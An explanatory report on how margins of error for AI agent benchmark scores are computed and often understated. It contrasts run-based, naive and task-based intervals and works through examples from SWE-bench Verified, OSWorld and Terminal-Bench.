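# Overstated confidence in published agent evaluation results

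## What an agent's score estimates and how its margin of error is computed

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, such as opening files, running commands or searching the web. Developers and outside evaluators test agents on a set of tasks, called a benchmark, and report the share that each agent completes. These percentages appear on public leaderboards, in the system cards that developers publish with new models, and in independent evaluators' reports. Readers use them to judge how capable an agent is and which of two agents is better.

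A percentage score from a limited number of tasks is an estimate with a margin of error, like an opinion poll result. Many scores are published without that margin. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. Other scores are published with a margin that doesn't measure the uncertainty the reader wants to know about.

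### Agents, tasks and runs

The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model. It gives the model its tools, manages how much of the earlier work the model can see, and runs the loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes in its definitions. No margin of error in this section covers a change of scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured the reliability of rankings on 22 agent benchmarks, using a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. Where the problem was too few scaffolds, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by less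 than 0.1.

A task is one problem with its own environment and check for success. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 tasks, all real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue and the code, and it succeeds if its change makes the failing tests pass without breaking the tests that already passed. One attempt at one task is a run, and one attempt at every task in the benchmark is a full run.

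The main score reported is usually pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. Evaluators estimate it by averaging the share of successful runs on each task. With one run per task, this is the fraction of tasks solved. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the probability that all of k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds three times in four on every task has a pass@1 of 75% but a pass^3 of about 42%.

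Repeating a full run rarely gives the same score. The model picks its words partly at random, so it may take different steps each time. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists tool errors, rate limits, timeouts and loosely written graders as other causes.

### These tasks, or tasks like these

Suppose an agent solves 325 of 500 tasks, or 65%. That number could estimate how often the agent succeeds on these exact 500 tasks, or how often it would succeed on tasks like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The two have nearly the same best estimate but different margins of error. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark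 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's own summary, *New Report*.

Most readers want generalized accuracy. For example, someone who buys a coding agent wants it to fix new issues, not the 500 that volunteers have already fixed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives exceptions where the specific questions are what matter, such as a driving test whose questions are public or an important open problem in mathematics. Otherwise, the choice of questions adds noise too. In Wang's example, two models that never change their answers take the same test of 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test would always give the same gap, but a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse it, because the number correct varies by about 5 from one set to the next.

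It is fair to object that benchmark tasks aren't drawn at random from a larger population. Builders collect tasks they can find and check, and the "population" of similar tasks is imaginary. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this about its own coding problems and calls the population reading an idealisation. Giving up the idealisation doesn't make the score more certain. The score then applies only to those tasks, and any broader claim needs another argument.

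### The variance of a score

Let p be the probability that the agent solves a given task in one run. Some tasks have a p near 1, some near 0, and some in between. The between-task variance, B, is the variance of p across tasks. Each run either passes or fails, so its result has variance p(1 − p) around the task's p. The within-task variance, W, is the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks.

Now pick one task at random and run it k times. The average of those k results can miss the agent's overall success rate because the task happens to be easy or hard, which contributes a variance of B. It can also miss because the runs happen to be lucky or unlucky, which contributes W/k. The two kinds of luck are unrelated, so the variances add up to B + W/k. Averaging over n independently chosen tasks divides the total by n:

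Var(score) = B/n + W/(nk)

The number of runs, k, appears only in the W term, so extra runs reduce the variance from luck in individual attempts, but only more tasks reduce B/n. If only these exact tasks matter, B/n drops out and the variance is W/(nk). An interval that includes both terms is called task-based, and one that reflects only the variation between full runs on the same tasks is called run-based. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, for publishing run-based intervals.

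*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) considers a case where difficulty is spread evenly, with p equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Then B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two runs per task cut the variance of the score by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

### One full run of 500 tasks

Take the agent with 325 successes out of 500 again, after a single full run. The textbook formula for the standard error of a proportion gives

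√(0.65 × 0.35 / 500) = 0.0213, or about 2.1 percentage points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±4.2 points, from 60.8% to 69.2%.

With one run per task, the ordinary standard error already includes both the variation between runs and the luck of the task selection, in the right proportions. B is the average of p² minus the square of the mean success rate m, and W is m minus the average of p². When they are added, the average of p² cancels, leaving m(1 − m), which is the quantity in the textbook formula. A developer can therefore report one full run without making a statistical mistake, as long as the report includes the ±4.2 margin of error.

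With only a single run per task, an evaluator can't separate B from W, and so can't compute the narrower interval for benchmark accuracy or tell whether more runs would be worth the money. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per task are enough to estimate the two separately.

The 95% describes the method, not the particular result. As *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, explains, intervals computed this way would contain the true value 95 times in 100 over many studies if all the assumptions held. Arawjo points out that AI developers usually draw error bars on charts one standard error to each side, which covers the true value only about 68% of the time. For the agent above, such a bar would run from 62.9% to 67.1%, about half the width of the 95% interval.

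*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula also usually gives intervals that are too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred tasks. In the extreme case, when an agent solves 10 tasks out of 10, the textbook standard error is zero, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval, an older alternative that works better on small samples, runs from 72% to 100%.

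### Repeated runs and clustered standard errors

Evaluators with the budget for it run each task several times. Five runs of 500 tasks produce 2,500 results, but these are not independent. Runs of the same task resemble each other because its difficulty stays the same. Using 2,500 instead of 500 in the formula gives the naive interval, which wrongly treats the results as independent.

How much they resemble each other is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, the share of the total variance that lies between tasks: ICC = B/(B + W). At an ICC of 1 every task either always succeeds or always fails, and a repeat run adds no information. At 0 all tasks are equally hard and repeat runs are as good as new tasks. Dividing the true variance, (B + W/k)/n, by the naive one, (B + W)/(nk), gives the design effect:

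1 + (k − 1) × ICC

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) traces this formula to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. The naive interval is too narrow by a factor of the square root of the design effect. The table shows the result for 500 tasks and a 65% success rate, assuming an ICC of 0.6.

| Runs per task | Naive 95% interval | Task-based 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.2 | ±4.2 |
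| 2 | ±3.0 | ±3.7 |
| 5 | ±1.9 | ±3.4 |
| 20 | ±0.9 | ±3.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±3.2 |

As runs are added, the naive interval keeps shrinking towards zero, while the correct one barely changes after the fifth run. Running 1,000 tasks once each would give a margin of error of ±3.0, which is narrower than unlimited runs on 500 tasks would give.

An ICC of 0.6 is plausible for agents. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. The ICC ranged from 0.304, for GPT-4o on the hardest level, to 0.774. Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, five times each, and found a median ICC of 0.744. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for four problems in five. Running each problem an unlimited number of times instead of once would have narrowed the typical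 model's interval by only 14%. But these models wrote code in a single turn at a low randomness setting, so agents that take many steps may well have more run noise to average away.

The naive formula is easy to use by mistake. Mustahsan and colleagues derive the correct variance, with B/n and W/(nk) as separate terms, and use it to show that adding new tasks improves precision more than adding new runs. But the standard error they recommend earlier in the same paper divides by the total number of runs, as though each were independent. With 64 runs per question and the ICCs they measured, a confidence interval based on that standard error would be four to seven times too narrow for generalized accuracy.

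The remedy is a clustered standard error. A cluster is a group of results that are likely to rise or fall together, such as the runs of one task. Miller's formula starts from the naive variance and adds, for every pair of results in the same cluster, the product of their differences from the overall mean. If results in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the mean, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. When every task has the same number of runs, averaging each task's runs and applying the ordinary formula to the 500 averages gives practically the same answer.

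Clusters can also be groups of related tasks. Miller, who works at Anthropic, computed both kinds of standard error for that company's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The naive standard error was 0.44 and the clustered one was 1.34, more than three times as large. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, and on RACE-H it was only 1.10. The factor of three on DROP came from questions that share a passage, though later writers sometimes cite it as if it came from repeated runs of one question.

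For coding agents, the obvious way to cluster tasks is by software project. Qiu analyzed the public results of 129 submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found a median ICC of 0.034 for tasks grouped by project, compared with roughly 0.74 for mathematics problems built from a common template. Even a correlation this small matters in large clusters. With 40 tasks from each project, the design effect is about 2.3, which widens the interval by about half. The margin of error needs to include this effect if the claim is about success on other projects, but not if it is only about further issues from the same 12 projects. The ±4.2 in the example above does not include it.

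### Comparing two agents

Suppose a second agent solves 300 of the same 500 tasks, or 60%. Its 95% interval runs from 55.7% to 64.3%, and the first agent's runs from 60.8% to 69.2%. The intervals overlap, so many readers would call the result a tie.

They could be wrong, because the two agents attempted the same tasks. If the sample happened to contain many hard ones, both scores suffered, and the gap between them may have barely changed. A paired comparison takes advantage of this. The evaluator subtracts one agent's result from the other's on each task and computes the standard error of those 500 differences. In symbols,

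Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where A and B are now the two agents' scores, and the covariance is positive when both find the same tasks hard.

The size of that covariance can't be calculated from the two scores alone. Suppose the first agent alone solves 55 of the tasks, the second alone solves 30, and they get the same result on the other 415. The gap of 5 points then has a standard error of 1.8, and its 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 8.6 points, which excludes zero. If instead the first alone solves 105 and the second alone solves 80, they can still score 65% and 60%, but the standard error rises to 2.7 and the interval includes zero. This is why it matters that evaluators publish results for each task.

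When they don't, Wang offers a rule of thumb from comparing thousands of pairs of models. With one run per task, the standard error of the difference between two models of similar strength is about equal to the standard error of one score, and this held on SWE-bench Verified. Two agents scoring near 65% on 500 tasks therefore need to differ by about 4.2 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Ignoring the fact that both agents ran the same tasks would raise that threshold to 5.9 points.

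Pairing also makes repeat runs more useful. Once the shared difficulty has cancelled out, a larger share of the remaining noise comes from variation between runs, which averaging can remove. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Overlap between error bars is generally a poor test of whether two scores differ. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, an article on household health surveys, explains that a formal test will find a significant difference if two 95% intervals don't overlap, and may still find one if they do. Two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, according to Arawjo, which is much stronger evidence than the usual threshold of 0.05 requires. Bars of one standard error can lead to the opposite mistake, because two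 that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.16 in an unpaired test, which is only weak evidence of a difference.

A non-significant result doesn't show that two agents are equal. If the gap between them is 3 points with a standard error of 2.1, the confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to +7.2, which is consistent with both a tie and a substantial lead. By Miller's formula for statistical power, a test this precise has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 6 points. Evaluators who want to claim that two agents are equally good need an equivalence test, which *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (2026) recommends. They choose in advance the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, then check that the data rule out anything larger. If that difference is 2 points, 500 tasks with one run each will not be enough.

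### Comparing many agents

A leaderboard of nine models has 36 pairs to compare. If all nine models were equally good, a 5% test on each pair would still find about two "significant" differences on average. Holm's correction guards against this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and requiring the smallest to be below 0.05/36, the next to be below 0.05/35, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

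None of these statistical tools is new. Miller's paper was the first to set them out in full for language model evaluations, and software has since made them easy to apply. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that takes a table of results by item and returns intervals, paired tests, clustered errors and corrected comparisons. Arawjo's package evalstats has similar functions and also marks groups of agents whose ranks are statistically tied.

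Chandrahas tried the library on nine models' published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points) were not significant. Their uncorrected p-values, from the ordinary formula, are between 0.017 and 0.029, so each gap would have been significant if tested alone. Chandrahas notes that some of the three might well have been significant under a paired test, which was impossible because results by question were not public. Small gaps are harder to establish on agent benchmarks, because the standard error at the same success rate is more than five times as large on 500 tasks as on 14,042, and many agent benchmarks have fewer than 500.

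## Single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the most widely used benchmark for coding agents. It contains 500 GitHub issues and uses unit tests to check the agents' fixes. Researchers and developers usually publish results as pass@1. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) write in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most researchers run the agent once on each task, and that too few say how many runs they did.

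The 16% figure in the previous section comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), for which 29 reviewers read 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024. Of these papers, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so the share that used statistical tests can't be higher than that. The figure is approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52 across all questions). It also covers language model benchmarks in general and stops in 2024.

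*FlyAOC* (2026) lists five influential agent benchmarks whose papers gave scores without confidence intervals or significance tests: SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld. It attributes this to cost, since every task can involve a long run with paid model calls. It adds that these papers mostly stressed large gaps between agents, which can be real even when no margin of error is reported. Some newer benchmarks run each task several times. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five trials per task, and the coding benchmark DeepSWE uses four.

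### Ten full runs of the same agent

Bjarnason and colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology measured how misleading a single run can be. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B trained further for agentic coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers used to train it.

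They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token (a word or piece of a word). They tested each model at its recommended temperature, between 0.2 and 1.0, and at 0, where it should always pick the most likely token. They ran each of the 12 resulting configurations on the full benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, the standard deviation between runs, and the gap between the worst and best runs.

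| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Worst to best (points) | Temperature 0 | Worst to best (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 2.2 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 5.0 | 22.3 ± 1.8 | 5.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 3.6 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 3.2 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 5.4 | 19.2 ± 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 3.2 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 6.0 |
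| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 4.8 | 35.4 ± 1.7 | 5.8 |

Noise of this size is too small to explain the large differences in the table. Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points higher in one scaffold than in the other, and DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower on nano-agent at temperature 0. But at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of one unchanged agent will differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about one time in six. If a developer adjusts a scaffold, runs the benchmark once and gains 2 points, the gain is very weak evidence that the adjustment helped.

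The ranges of 2.2 to 6.0 points that the abstract reports first are distances between the best and worst runs, not margins of error. They depend on the number of runs. For normally distributed scores, the range averages 1.1 standard deviations with two runs, 3.1 with ten and 3.7 with twenty. A 95% run-based interval around one run is 3.9 standard deviations wide, or ±2.9 points at the median noise. For the average of ten runs, the interval is about ±0.9 points.

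Temperature 0 didn't reduce the noise. The standard deviation was higher than at the recommended temperature in four of the six rows and equal in the other two. Bjarnason and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, but ten runs are too few to establish an increase. Pooled over the six rows, the variance at temperature 0 was about 1.5 times as large, and a ratio that far from 1 would occur by chance about one time in six.

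### How identical runs come apart

In practice, a model sometimes produces different text from the same prompt even at temperature 0. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on how the server splits up the work and which other requests it handles at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards depends partly on that token.

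Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs to find the first token that differed. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median position of that token was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature 0. Even at temperature 0, the runs diverged within the first 1% of the agent's work.

One example is a task from Django, a framework for building websites. The agent had to add a method to a class called Paginator so that programmers could loop over its pages directly. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. Then the first continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the syntax. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

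The example shows how a trivial difference can change a result, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Nearly all pairs of runs diverge early, but most tasks still end the same way each time. The paper also predicts that longer tasks will amplify the noise, though its experiment didn't test this.

### Passing once and passing every time

Ten runs of each task were also enough to estimate pass@5, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds, and pass^5, the probability that all five do. Both estimates used every possible set of five runs out of the ten. If an agent solved a task in eight runs, for example, 56 of the 252 possible sets contain only successes, so the task's score in the pass^5 average is 22%.

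DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The difference between pass@5 and pass^5 means that five attempts would, on average, give mixed results on 37% of the tasks. Devstral-2 on nano-agent had 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%, so its results would be mixed on 27%. The paper's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but DeepSWE-preview's gap is 37.4 points. According to the results section, 24.9 is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5.

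Pass@5 is useful to someone who can recognise the one good attempt among five, perhaps because good tests exist, and pass^5 to someone who needs the agent to work every time. The two figures are not the ends of an error bar on pass@1.

Two agents can have similar pass@1 scores but differ widely in consistency. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 scored 66.50% on pass@1 and GPT-5.4 scored 65.36%, a difference well within the margin of error. But Opus 5 passed all 20 attempts on 47.53% of the tasks, while the model with the 65.36% score did so on only 25.25%, according to a figure from an earlier version of the study quoted in LayerLens' *The test your agent never took*.

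### How many runs a comparison needs

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend choosing the number of runs with a power calculation. Suppose two agents each complete n full runs, and each agent's score varies between runs with standard deviation σ. The difference between their averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, an observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For a true gap of δ to pass that threshold 80% of the time, it must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for n gives

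n = 2(σ(1.96 + 0.84)/δ)²

With σ = 1.5 and δ = 2 points, n is 8.8, so each agent needs 9 full runs. Halving the gap to 1 point quadruples the number to 36. Detecting a 1-point gap would take 8 runs per agent at the lowest noise in the study (0.7 points) and 51 at the highest (1.8 points). If each agent runs only once, the smallest gap that the test can reliably detect at σ = 1.5 is 5.9 points.

The number of runs needed is uncertain when σ, the standard deviation of scores across runs, is estimated from only a few runs. If a developer runs a new agent ten times and estimates σ at 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true σ is roughly 1.0 to 2.7 points. Detecting a 1-point gap could then take from 17 to 118 runs.

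A team with only one task of its own faces much more noise, because it can't average over 500 results. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the whole spread between the six averages. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each. Although three runs are too few to compare agents, keeping the best of three that obeyed the task's rules reliably gave a better program than a single attempt.

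### What more runs leave uncertain

The power calculation holds the 500 tasks fixed, so it gives the number of runs needed to show that one agent is better on those tasks. It does not estimate how either agent would perform on other tasks, because it includes W from the previous section's variance formula but not B.

The standard deviation between runs often leaves out the larger part of a score's uncertainty. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent, the ordinary standard error of a single run is 2.2 points, and the standard deviation between runs is 1.1. Variation between runs therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the variance. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, it accounts for about half. The margin of about ±4 points on a single-run score already includes the noise that Bjarnason and colleagues found, so that noise doesn't have to be added. Their results are still a valid criticism of developers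 who publish the score without a margin.

Pairing reduces the uncertainty from the choice of tasks but doesn't remove it. For two agents that both resemble Devstral-2 on nano-agent, Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 2.2 points for the difference between their single-run scores. Run noise from the two agents contributes 1.6 points and, because variances add, the choice of tasks contributes about 1.5. Even with unlimited runs, the agents would have to be about 2.9 points apart for the difference to be significant on tasks like these. Nine runs of each agent could establish a 2-point lead on the 500 issues but leave it unclear which agent would do better on another 500 like them.

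### Repeat runs of stronger models

The best configuration in the KTH study solved 64% of the tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports that by July 2026 the two leading entries on the public leaderboard had each solved 396 of 500, or 79.2%. Variation between runs has to shrink as scores approach 100%. An agent that averages 95% on 500 independent tasks can't have a standard deviation above 1.0 point between runs.

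LayerLens, which sells an evaluation service, has published the results of two full runs of Qwen3.7 Max on SWE-bench Verified in the same scaffold. The scores were 70.6% and 72.8%. The agent passed 332 tasks both times, 21 only in the first run and 32 only in the second, so 53 tasks changed outcome. A paired test uses just those 53:

z = (32 − 21)/√53 ≈ 1.5

The 2.2-point gap isn't significant (p ≈ 0.13), which is the correct result because both runs used the same agent. If a developer had presented the runs as an old and a new version, the gap would have looked like progress.

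The 53 changes also give an estimate of the noise. Two runs of a task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so W is about half the share of tasks that changed, or 0.053. The standard deviation between full runs is therefore √(0.053/500), or about 1.0 point, within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on weaker models. LayerLens cautions that timeouts or unreliable tests may have caused some of the changes. The share of tasks passed in both runs was 66.4%, and the share passed at least once was 77%. Neither estimates pass@1, so LayerLens goes too far in suggesting that the two runs support any headline score between them. The task-based 95% interval around the average of the two runs is 68.0% to 75.4%.

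The same check is possible for newer models because Li and colleagues publish standard errors that treat the tasks as a sample. The ordinary formula gives the standard error for one run, and the drop in standard error after 20 runs shows how much of it came from variation between runs. The last column of the table is calculated from that drop.

| Model | pass@1 (%) | Standard error, one run | Standard error, 20 runs | Implied standard deviation between runs |
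|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

All four values fall between 0.7 and 1.8 points, so the paper's figures seem to hold for stronger models on a benchmark of about the same size. Running every task nineteen more times narrowed the margin of error by less than a tenth for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but by more than a quarter for Kimi-K3.

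Other recent coding studies also found that task outcomes vary between runs. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 web development tasks changed outcome between two runs at temperature 0, as did 12.7% of 820 tasks with a second model, compared with 10.6% for Qwen3.7 Max. Such changes mostly cancel out in the total score. In *AgentLens* (2026), half of the 32 scenarios had mixed results across five identical runs of GLM-5.1, but the overall index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

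Noise is larger on small benchmarks, even with the newest models. Scores from three runs of GPT-6 Astra on the 32 tasks of *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which scores agents on making programs faster, had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. *Accelerate Bench* concludes that differences of a few points between single runs don't establish a ranking. In the *EvoWeb* (2026) results table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 are only 0.001 apart, but both models' grades varied by about 0.025 between three runs. Claude Fable 5's grades varied by only 0.004, so a margin of error measured on one model can't safely be applied to another.

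Liu and colleagues found five combinations of scaffold and model that appeared more than once on the public leaderboard, with scores 13 to 116 tasks apart. The entries had different dates, and developers may well have changed their scaffolds in between, so these gaps can't be attributed to run noise alone.

### Computer-use agents

Agents that operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard also give inconsistent results. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) repeated runs on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. GPT-5, running in a scaffold called Agent S3, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of the tasks and in all ten on about 36%. Even at temperature 0, with server software that removes the effect of other requests on rounding, three smaller models passed fewer tasks in all three of three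 attempts than in an average attempt. Some of the inconsistency came from vague instructions. When the researchers rewrote these to state what the checker tested for, the share of tasks that GPT-5 passed three times out of three rose from 45% to 58%.

Scores on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model's scores on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs. Such variation is weak evidence of how much the average over a whole benchmark varies. In *ComponentBench* (2026), two runs on 278 tasks deviated by at most 1.4%, and the main rankings stayed the same.

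In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) examine a different kind of noise in computer-use agents, variation in the outcome of training. They trained the same model repeatedly to correct specific mistakes. Retesting a finished model gave the same result, but the outcome of training depended heavily on which examples they had happened to collect and on unexplained variation between training runs. They calculate that if training were that unpredictable, a published improvement of 7.7 points would have the wrong sign 33% to 44% of the time. This estimate uses a standard deviation of about 30 points, based on how often a model made one particular correction, and success over a full benchmark probably varies much less. The result is a good reason to repeat the training before crediting a method, but it doesn't give a margin of error for a finished agent's score.

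The strongest agents can have almost no run noise. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks and report a score of 90.8 ± 1.8%, including partial credit. The agent earned full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on 2 tasks in four runs, and on 6 tasks in none. Counting only full credit, it succeeded in 87.2% of attempts, with a standard error of about 0.6 points from run noise. Treating the 50 tasks as a random sample raises the standard error to about 4.6 points. Aggarwal and colleagues selected the 50 to mirror a larger set of 295, so they should represent that set better than a random sample would. But the ±1.8 leaves out most of the uncertainty about how the agent would do on other computer tasks.

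## Run-based and task-based intervals on Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a written instruction and a command line inside a container, which is an isolated copy of a computer system. When the agent stops, tests check the container's final state. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) announced the second version in November 2025, after users had found faulty tasks in the first. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the benchmark is a joint project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute, and the new version has 89 curated tasks, each with a human-written solution. Every leaderboard entry is based on at least five runs per task, or at least 445 runs in total, and each score is shown with a margin of error.

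Those 445 runs can produce three different 95% intervals. In the example below, the widest is about 3.5 times as wide as the narrowest, which is the kind the leaderboard uses.

### Terminal-Bench's method

Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, give the formula that they attribute to Terminal-Bench and to DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 coding tasks. The evaluator scores each of the five full runs separately, takes the standard deviation s of the five scores, and computes

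margin = 1.96 × s/√5

With four runs, the divisor would be √4. All the scores come from the same tasks, so a hard task lowers them all alike and adds nothing to s. The margin is therefore run-based. Snorkel AI, one of the project's supporters, also describes the margin as reflecting run-to-run variance in *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, its page on a later version. Wang, who criticised Terminal-Bench for this practice, runs a website that lists each benchmark's total standard error and, separately, the part due to the choice of questions.

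Some published margins may not include the 1.96 multiplier. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has the same 89 tasks with some repaired, shows margins of ±1.1 to ±1.7 points for its 17 entries, with no method beside them. The top entry is 83.8% ± 1.2. If the 1.2 is a 95% margin, the agent must have been extremely consistent, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.88. If it is one standard error, the correlation is about 0.53. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, found correlations of 0.5 to 0.8 on version 2.0, so one standard error is more likely. Error bars of one standard error are too short for 95% confidence, even for a claim about these exact tasks.

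### Three intervals from the same 445 runs

Suppose an agent scores 65% on the 89 tasks, with five runs per task, and assume an intraclass correlation of 0.7, which is within the range reported in the LessWrong analysis.

A single pass-or-fail result has a variance of 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Of this, 70% lies between tasks and 30% between runs of the same task:

B = 0.7 × 0.2275 = 0.159

W = 0.3 × 0.2275 = 0.068

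The run-based interval leaves out B and averages W over all 445 runs. Its standard error is

√(0.068/445) = 0.0124,

and 1.96 times that is 2.4 points. The leaderboard formula leads to the same place. Full runs of this agent would have a standard deviation of √(0.068/89), or about 2.8 points, and 1.96 × 2.8/√5 is again about 2.4.

The naive interval treats the 445 results as independent:

√(0.2275/445) = 0.0226, or ±4.4 points at 95%.

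The task-based interval averages the run noise over five runs but divides everything by the number of tasks:

√((0.159 + 0.068/5)/89) = 0.0440, or ±8.6 points at 95%.

So the same score of 65% could appear with an interval of 62.6% to 67.4% for the fixed tasks, 56.4% to 73.6% for new tasks, or 60.6% to 69.4% under the naive calculation. The naive interval is almost twice as wide as it should be for the fixed tasks and half as wide as it should be for new ones. The LessWrong analysis also found that treating all 52,104 runs in its data as independent halved the intervals.

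The next table repeats the calculation for the range of correlations that the LessWrong analysis reported.

| Intraclass correlation | Run-based | Naive | Task-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±3.1 | ±4.4 | ±7.7 |
| 0.7 | ±2.4 | ±4.4 | ±8.6 |
| 0.8 | ±2.0 | ±4.4 | ±9.1 |

As an agent's results on each task become more consistent across runs, its run-based interval narrows and its task-based interval widens. An agent that nearly always passes or nearly always fails each task therefore gets a narrow published margin, even though its score depends more than other agents' scores on which tasks are in the benchmark.

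Extra runs would barely narrow the task-based interval. With fifty runs per task instead of five, the interval in the example would still be ±8.3. To get a task-based interval of ±2.4 with five runs per task, Terminal-Bench would need more than 1,100 tasks.

One can also work backwards from a published margin to a task-based interval. On the version 4.0 leaderboard that Snorkel AI reproduces, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 64.8% ± 3.1 on 66 tasks. With five runs per task, which fits the published percentages, the naive standard error is 2.6 points. The standard error from run noise alone can't exceed that except by chance, so the ±3.1 must be a 95% margin rather than a standard error. It implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.64 and a task-based interval of about ±9.7, three times as wide as the published interval.

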